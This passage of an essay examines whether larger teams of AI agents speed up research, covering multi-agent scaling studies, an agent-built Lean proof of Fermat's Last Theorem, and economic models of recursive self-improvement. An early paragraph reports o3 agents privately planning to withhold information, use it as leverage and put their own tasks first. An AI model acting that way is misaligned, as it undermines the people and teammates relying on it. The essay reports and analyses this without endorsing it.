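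A bigger problem was that some agents did not share information. The ten o3 agents completed a sixth of the possible tasks, and 39 percent of their private notes mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting their own tasks first. When the software answered every request automatically, they completed 194 tasks instead of 34. The agents could do the work and lost nothing by sharing, so neither lack of skill nor the time spent communicating explains the shortfall.

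Better management sometimes helped more than a bigger team. Ten GPT-5-mini agents completed 157 tasks after the researchers told them to request what they needed, send what others asked for and submit finished work immediately. Twenty agents without those instructions completed 121. Giving o3 agents a small bonus for sharing raised their output to 100 tasks, compared with 73 for a team twice the size. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini gained more from extra agents than from either the instructions or the bonus.

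Extra agents help least when the work cannot be divided. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had up to eight agents discuss exam questions. The agents spoke in turn for three rounds, reading everything the others had said, and the first agent then wrote the answer. With the larger models, accuracy often rose and then fell as the group grew. In a version that kept the amount of text constant, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61 percent in abstract algebra with two agents, 73 with four and 65 with eight.

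The group answered 17 questions three times, getting 31, 37 and 33 right out of 51, so chance could easily explain the peak at four agents. The pattern is somewhat more convincing because it also appeared in several subjects and in a different debate format. Even so, it shows the effect of adding more agents to a discussion of one algebra problem, whereas a laboratory would normally give newcomers other problems.

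In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks recommended organizing large teams like surgical teams, with one excellent programmer designing and writing the program while specialists provide support. He credited the idea to the programmer Harlan Mills. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) adapts this structure to AI agents that develop small web applications.

They began by varying the number of agents from 1 to 32, without the surgical arrangement. The number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per agent was lowest at around eight agents. The researchers call this the most efficient team size, but the measure is misleading, because splitting a fixed job among more agents reduces each one's share even if the team as a whole wastes effort. Total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so a single agent used the fewest. Neither measure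 shows which team finished first.

Wu and colleagues then compared their surgical team with Claude Code, used as a single coding agent, on five applications. The team completed an average of 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code. The team took an average of 214 seconds and Claude Code took 160, but most of the difference came from one application. On the other four, the team was about 6 percent slower.

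This is a limited test of the idea. The coordinator handed most of the programming to specialists, whereas Brooks wanted the surgeon to do it. The researchers also did not vary the size of the surgical team, so the results do not show whether the arrangement allows a team to grow. And because one agent could finish the job in under three minutes, a team could save little time.

None of these experiments gave the same large project to teams of ten and of a hundred agents and recorded how many days each team took. Such an experiment would be the closest equivalent to asking whether more physicists would have brought the bomb test forward.

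### Which results may date quickly

The five studies mostly used models from 2024 and 2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models are most likely to change the results that depend on agents calculating wrongly, answering too early or failing to submit finished work. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did steadily worse as the group grew, while models about ten times larger often benefited from a few extra agents. Still more capable models might benefit from adding a few more agents than that.

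Better models could also make teams less useful, because other agents add little when one can already do the task. Kim and colleagues found this pattern above 45 percent, and in July 2026 they published *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*. But people will probably give stronger models larger projects, for which one agent is again too slow.

More capable models do not always cooperate better. In Yadav and colleagues' company, o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini, and across all eight models general ability was almost unrelated to the number of tasks completed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found coordination problems in more recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. It simulated groups of people who shared something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, the groups did worse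 when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody, and some teams of agents stalled as they grew. Appointing a leader and stating priorities helped agents share a budget.

Those agents were looking after different people's interests, which agents on a research project would not normally have to do. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another like tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result, but they still have trouble working as long-lived colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

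Results that follow from the task itself are the least likely to become outdated. For example, a second agent has nothing useful to do in a three-step crafting job, however intelligent it is.

### A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026, Anthropic used newer models for a project thousands of times larger than these test tasks. The goal was a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in the language Lean so that a program could check every step. The theorem, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

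According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, dozens of AI agents completed the proof in about eleven days, in a run that started on August 7, 2026. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. It builds on an existing library of formal mathematics and on earlier work by people who had begun formalizing the theorem.

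The agents worked from a shared map of the proof, in which each entry was a statement that one of them had to prove. Lean lets users assume an unproved statement and work out what follows from it, so one agent can prove a late step while another is still proving the early step it relies on. This removes much of the waiting that would otherwise slow down a long proof.

It is risky to assume a statement is true, because any work that builds on it is useless if the statement is false. Los Alamos took a similar risk with the plutonium gun, but the agents could usually test an assumption much sooner. Other agents checked most statements before work on them began, and caught several false ones.

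The team also got faster. It had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth, and it averaged nearly 4,000 a day over the last five days. This does not measure returns to team size, because theorems vary in difficulty and the number of agents may have changed. But there is no sign that all but a few agents ran out of work near the end, as might happen in a project with a long critical path. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

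Little of the agents' successful work was redundant. They proved about 30,300 statements, and all but about 800 were part of the final argument. That count excludes failed attempts, so it does not measure the total effort wasted.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later, much larger run in which a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof using general-purpose tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published the same day in November, reports that the company's new models took 30 hours to formalize the theorem.

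If that was the thousand-agent run, a much larger team finished about nine times faster. That would imply a λ between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on whether "dozens" meant 24 agents or 90. The true figure is probably lower, because the newer model was also more capable and the company had learned from the first run. Anthropic could settle the question by repeating the job with 50 agents and the same model.

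The work on Fermat's Last Theorem divided into thousands of pieces, and the agents began with a nearly complete plan because they could follow the main steps of the published argument by the mathematicians Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. The eleven days don't include the years that mathematicians spent finding that argument. Vaccine developers also moved quickly in 2020 partly because earlier researchers had done the slow part.

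### Why large teams need automatic checks

A program, Lean, could also check the agents' proofs without anyone reading them. Programmers can similarly check part of their work by running tests.

Without such a check, the people supervising the agents would soon have become the bottleneck, and extra agents would only have added to the work waiting for review. If a mathematician had needed ten minutes for each of the 29,511 theorems, checking them all would have taken nearly 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

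Checks also stop small error rates from ruining a large result. If each of the 29,511 theorems has a 99.99 percent chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5 percent. With a reliable checker, an agent that makes a mistake learns of it quickly and tries again before other agents build on the result. Large software teams in QSM's data seem to have lost much of their time advantage because they had to fix defects later.

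A coordinating agent can do some of this checking when no program can. Kim and colleagues estimate that coordination failures multiplied errors by 17.2 in teams whose agents worked separately, but by 4.4 in teams with a coordinator. These figures are based on the amount of extra work in the agents' records and exaggerate the practical difference. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

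Automatic checks do not cover everything that matters. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Software tests find only the faults they are written to detect. The Fermat proof is correct, but most of it is not yet in a form suitable for the main library of Lean mathematics, so people would have to do more work before others could easily build on it.

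### Research that no program can check

Most research has no checker, and a researcher must often decide what question to ask. The scaling experiments tested little of this kind of work, because the experimenters mostly scored the agents against known answers or fixed requirements. It is therefore unclear how much of the Fermat team's speed would carry over to such research.

Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, like researchers who had the same training. Li and colleagues describe a discussion of a philosophy question in which most of eight agents repeated the answer their model already favored, and this outweighed earlier confusion. That answer happened to be right. In new research the favored answer might be wrong, and more copies would then make the mistake look better supported.

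Someone also has to choose among the agents' attempts. Agents on the Fermat project caught one another's mistakes, but they were judging whether mathematical statements were true. If agents judge poorly which finding matters or which draft is best, adding more agents as reviewers will not help much, and people will have to read the drafts.

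## Would abundant AI researchers face the same limits?

Suppose AI agents could do everything a good scientist does at a desk, including judging which findings matter. A company could then have as many researchers as its computers could run. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that effective compute, which counts both additional hardware and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, the world could run a thousand times as many copies of a given model after three years. By comparison, the Rad Lab took nearly five years to increase its scientists and engineers about 40-fold.

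The number of AI researchers may grow more slowly than this, because better models may need more computing power and companies also need their computers for experiments and other work.

### Talent and onboarding

By late 1941, OSRD research had already involved most of the country's top physicists, and the Rad Lab could create a division only when it had someone to lead it. Copying AI agents removes this kind of scarcity, because a company with one agent that can lead a division can run as many copies of it as it can afford.

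The ability of the best available AI model still matters. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects to growth models in which enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. These models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Similarly, a thousand copies of a mediocre AI researcher could run many routine tests without ever having the idea that a better one would have.

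AI researchers would need almost no onboarding time. In the earlier example of Brooks's law, newcomers who took a month to become useful sped up a project only if it had more than a month and a half left. The break-even point in that example is always one and a half times the onboarding period, so agents that needed only an hour to read the project's files would be worth adding until the last hour and a half.

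The files have to contain what the newcomers need, though. Much of what Los Alamos understood about the motion of fluids came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, and an agent cannot read a conversation that nobody recorded. Liang points out that current agents do not change their underlying model while they work on a task. They therefore have to record what they learn during a project in notes. But a company can also copy an experienced agent along with its notes, whereas Los Alamos could not duplicate Robert Bacher to divide up his committee work.

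### Communication and duplicated ideas

If each of a thousand AI agents writes a page of results an hour, an agent following all the others has to read 999 pages an hour. Making every agent ten times faster does not help, because each then has ten times as much to read. Large teams of agents would therefore need groups, summaries and shared records for the same reason that growing laboratories did, although the agents could set them up faster.

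People may be the slowest to read the agents' results. In Liang's model, people check a share of those results and make the decisions that the agents cannot infer. In simulations where 30 percent of decisions were new to the agents, better agents cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but a project twice as large still took twice the human effort.

Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the assumptions. One is that people have to inspect part of everything the agents produce, which is untrue where a program can check the work. Another is that people set the goals. A company could remove the bottleneck by letting agents choose their own research directions, but it would have much less control over what they worked on.

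The effect of copying AI models on duplicated ideas is harder to predict. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses a λ of 0.75, at which a hundredfold increase in research effort makes research only about 30 times faster. But it cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of this apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so each expansion draws in weaker ones. Copies of an AI model do not get worse as their number grows. If that halved the gap between λ and 1, λ would rise to 0.875, and a thousand times as many researchers would produce about 420 times the output instead of 180.

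On the other hand, copies of one model may all come up with the same approach first. A shared task list can stop two agents from running the same test, much as OSRD's medical branch divided malaria compounds among chemists, but it cannot include an approach that none of the agents has come up with. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model's training has left it unable to find the solution to a problem. The chance of success then cannot exceed 80%, however many copies work on the problem. If three different models each had an independent 20% chance of being unable to find the solution, the chance that at least one could find it would be 99.2%. Real models are trained on much of the same text, so using three would help less.

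### A thousand times the researchers

Adding people never sped up a chain of reasoning in which each step depended on the last. An AI agent can speed it up if it thinks faster than a person, but it cannot make a metal casting cool or a patient respond to a drug any sooner.

Suppose a program spends 30 percent of its time waiting for physical events, 20 percent on thinking that has to happen in order, and 50 percent on work that can be divided evenly among researchers. The table shows how long the program would take with a thousand times as many researchers, researchers who think ten times faster, or both. Times are shares of the original duration.

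| Change | Waiting | Serial thought | Divisible work | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times the researchers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Thinking 10 times faster | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Both, with half the waiting | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

The original team would gain more from thinking ten times faster than from having a thousand times as many members. With both changes, waiting would take up 94 percent of the remaining time, and infinitely fast thinking would raise the speedup only from 3.1 to 3.3. Any further speedup would require the researchers to find ways to wait less.

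The result depends heavily on the starting shares. Proving a theorem involves almost no waiting for physical events. If 20 percent of that work is serial thought and the rest is divisible, the same two changes make it about 50 times faster. But faster designers could have saved almost no time on Moderna's vaccine, which took two days to design.

### How easily thought replaces experiments

The example above treats waiting time as fixed, except in the last row. Researchers often have some choice. They can think longer and run fewer experiments, or try many things and see what works. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can make this trade. If research labor (L) and experimental resources (K) have equal weights, a standard formula is

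output = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Both inputs start at 1. The table shows output when labor rises and the experimental resources stay the same.

| σ | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 266 | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes Amdahl's law with half the work serial, so the result matches the second row of the previous table. At σ = 2 the same researchers raise output 266-fold, because they can do most of what the experiments did.

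For a thousandfold increase in labor, it matters less than it might seem whether σ is above or below 1. Discussions often focus on that threshold because output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. But raising σ from 0.9 to 1 less than doubles output, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increases output more than eightfold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. If computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing per researcher. The estimate of σ is the percentage change in computing per researcher for each 1 percent change in relative prices.

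Computing became much cheaper, and the companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of spending. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labor and computing replace each other easily.

Whitfill and Wu then measured the experimental input differently, because researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The best models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as buyers usually do when something becomes more expensive and they have no good replacement for it. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that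 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Which of the two results holds depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they could reliably predict a large model's behavior from a model one-thousandth its size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at it, computing power would limit them less.

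The data are too weak to choose between the estimates. The staff counts include people who were not researchers, and some of the salaries come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. The assumption also means that the second version uses training compute to explain a ratio calculated from training compute, which probably accounts for much of its 98 percent fit.

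Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different figure, with 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Replacing one constant ratio with another would not change either σ, but a ratio that moved over the decade could change both.

### AI research that produces better AI researchers

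Unlike wartime physicists, AI researchers may build better versions of themselves, so a modest gain could lead to further gains, a process called recursive self-improvement. Economists ask whether this process could keep accelerating without more computing or more people.

For Whitfill and Wu, the answer depends on σ. If σ is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the gains from extra AI labor eventually reach a limit. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each advance made the next much easier, and in that case human researchers could have started the acceleration themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

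Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid estimating σ by asking how much a more capable model raises research productivity and how much that research improves the next model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents arrived.

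A 9 percent gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4 over ten points, and a 15 percent gain multiplies it by about 4. The 9 percent figure comes from engineers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which may be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues see signs that the figure has recently been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They expect some accelerations to be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient cuts the total cost by only about half, because the other process still costs as much as before. Some improvements also have natural limits. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, even perfect code can only double the speed.

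Tadepalli's model separates progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing. Both have to improve quickly, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress if only efficiency improves, and the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks if only capability improves.

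If some research tasks still require people, those tasks limit how much AI can raise research capacity, but the limit depends heavily on the share of tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which here measures how easily one research task can make up for another. With that value, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labor raises research capacity to about 6 times what human researchers could manage alone. If AI can do 90 percent, the ceiling is about 370 times, so in theory the people doing the last tenth of the work could be a serious bottleneck and still allow an enormous speedup.

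Tadepalli estimates from recent data that each doubling of cumulative research effort produces 1.07 doublings in efficiency and 3.45 in the measure of capability. Both numbers must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and they do in 49 percent of simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of the simulations, and estimates of how fast it improves differ by a factor of ten.

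The 49 percent comes from a model that uses computing only to run AI researchers, not their experiments, so it is not a forecast. If experiments are as hard to replace as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implies, the chance is much lower.

### What the AI companies' data show

If extra AI labor were already greatly speeding up AI research, the models should be improving faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports one measure of improvement, pretraining loss, for 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own code.

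METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Coding agents became much more useful at around the same time, so they may have contributed to the faster decline.

Another explanation does not require AI researchers. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once, using computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The long flat stretch in the data fits this account. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which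 was almost three years older. The blog also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and that OpenAI admits the sample of test data is small.

Measures of what finished models can do give less reason to think that progress suddenly sped up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR note on why the Epoch index shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

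The index does show earlier changes of pace. The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused the first change. Both companies may have gained from training their models to reason at length, which Anthropic did on a large scale later than OpenAI. If so, the second doubling is weak evidence that AI labor is speeding up research.

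Loss can also miss progress. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool. But the paper points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If AI agents mainly speed up work on that stage, the loss figures will not reflect the speedup.

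Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks more efficient use of computing, rather than more computing, is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Researchers find efficient methods by running experiments, and a company can use a great deal of computing on those experiments before training its final model with little. So even if the employee is right, this does not show that thought can replace experiments.

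Some of the progress may also come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of the public data and public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and methods. Many agents could filter and rewrite text at once, since that work is easy to divide. But if a model needs data that nobody has recorded, someone has to collect it.

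Companies' internal figures show more directly how much AI adds to research labor, but they are hard to interpret. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its less polished research, Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa argues in one note that coding agents have therefore made individual researchers more than twice as productive, but others at METR disagree.

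One would expect the gap between eight and two if code is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding took half of researchers' time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that the other work limits code output less than in this example or that much of the extra code is of little use.

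METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might still not settle how much of the progress came from AI labor.

### Biology and weapons

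AI research has an advantage over most experimental science because its experiments run on computers. An agent can start one without ordering parts or recruiting patients, and a program can often score the result. But researchers still have to wait for training runs, and according to gw, outsiders usually estimate that the largest take three or four months. If a new generation of models takes six months, including three for the final training run, making the rest of the work instant would only double the pace, unless the researchers also found a way to shorten the run.

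More efficient algorithms offer only limited help with this. Whitfill and Wu note that they reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but also make the company's best model equivalent to a larger one. If the company divides its computers in the same way, it can therefore run only as many experiments near that size as before.

Experiments in biology and weapons engineering need inputs such as patients, animals, machine shops and fissile material. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the need for such inputs, and for running some experiments in sequence, would limit what a large supply of AI researchers could achieve, but they still think AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. With λ at 0.75, that would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort over the decade. In their conservative scenario, effort rises ten-million-fold, enough for more than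 three centuries of progress if physical limits are ignored.

Part of their answer to the physical limits is that overall progress depends on the average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly even if drug trials stayed slow. That is a good argument about the whole economy, but it is much weaker for a crash program, because a government that needs a vaccine cannot substitute a century of progress in mathematics.

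Their other answer, which is more relevant to such a program, is that with a huge supply of thought, experimental fields could develop better theories, design far better experiments and learn more from old data. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, is one example. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had already measured, and it has predicted more than 200 million others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimenters would have needed about 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one. But they note that it mainly predicts a protein's final shape, while experiments reveal further details that matter for drugs.

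In the example with 30 percent waiting, abundant and faster researchers could achieve a tenfold speedup, or a century of progress in a decade, only if such methods also removed nearly three-quarters of the waiting. That is conceivable where most of the waiting is for screening tests that a good model could replace, as AlphaFold replaced many measurements. It is much harder when the remaining experiment is a trial of one drug in people, because the trial has to last long enough for the drug to work and for side effects to appear.

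MacAskill and Moorhouse also test what happens if research gets harder to divide as more researchers join. In a calculation suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, λ starts at 0.75 but falls as the researchers use up the tasks they can do in parallel.

| Increase in researchers | Speedup if λ stays at 0.75 | Speedup if λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

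Neither column allows for ideas getting harder to find. The paper acknowledges that with a falling λ, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. Nobody has data on a thousandfold increase in researchers, so choosing between the columns is mostly a matter of judgment. The falling λ seems more realistic for a program with a single goal, because such a program has fewer separate tasks to assign.

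Abundant AI researchers could do the most good for vaccine development before an emergency. They could prepare designs against many families of viruses, as people working on MERS did for coronaviruses. Once an outbreak began, they could plan trials and stop hospitals from running hundreds of trials too small to be useful. But they could not make volunteers' immune systems respond faster, and official procedures would cause some of the delay. US regulators met to consider the Pfizer and BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

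Weapons engineers can simulate an explosion if they know the relevant physics, so abundant researchers could replace some tests with calculation. A thousand good AI theorists at Los Alamos in 1943 might have seen the promise of implosion months before von Neumann's visit. But without a sample or better nuclear data, they could not have calculated how much of the troublesome isotope the Tennessee reactor's plutonium would contain. In the summer of 1945, they would still have had to wait for the plutonium and the molds, unless they had already designed a bomb that needed less plutonium or no molds.
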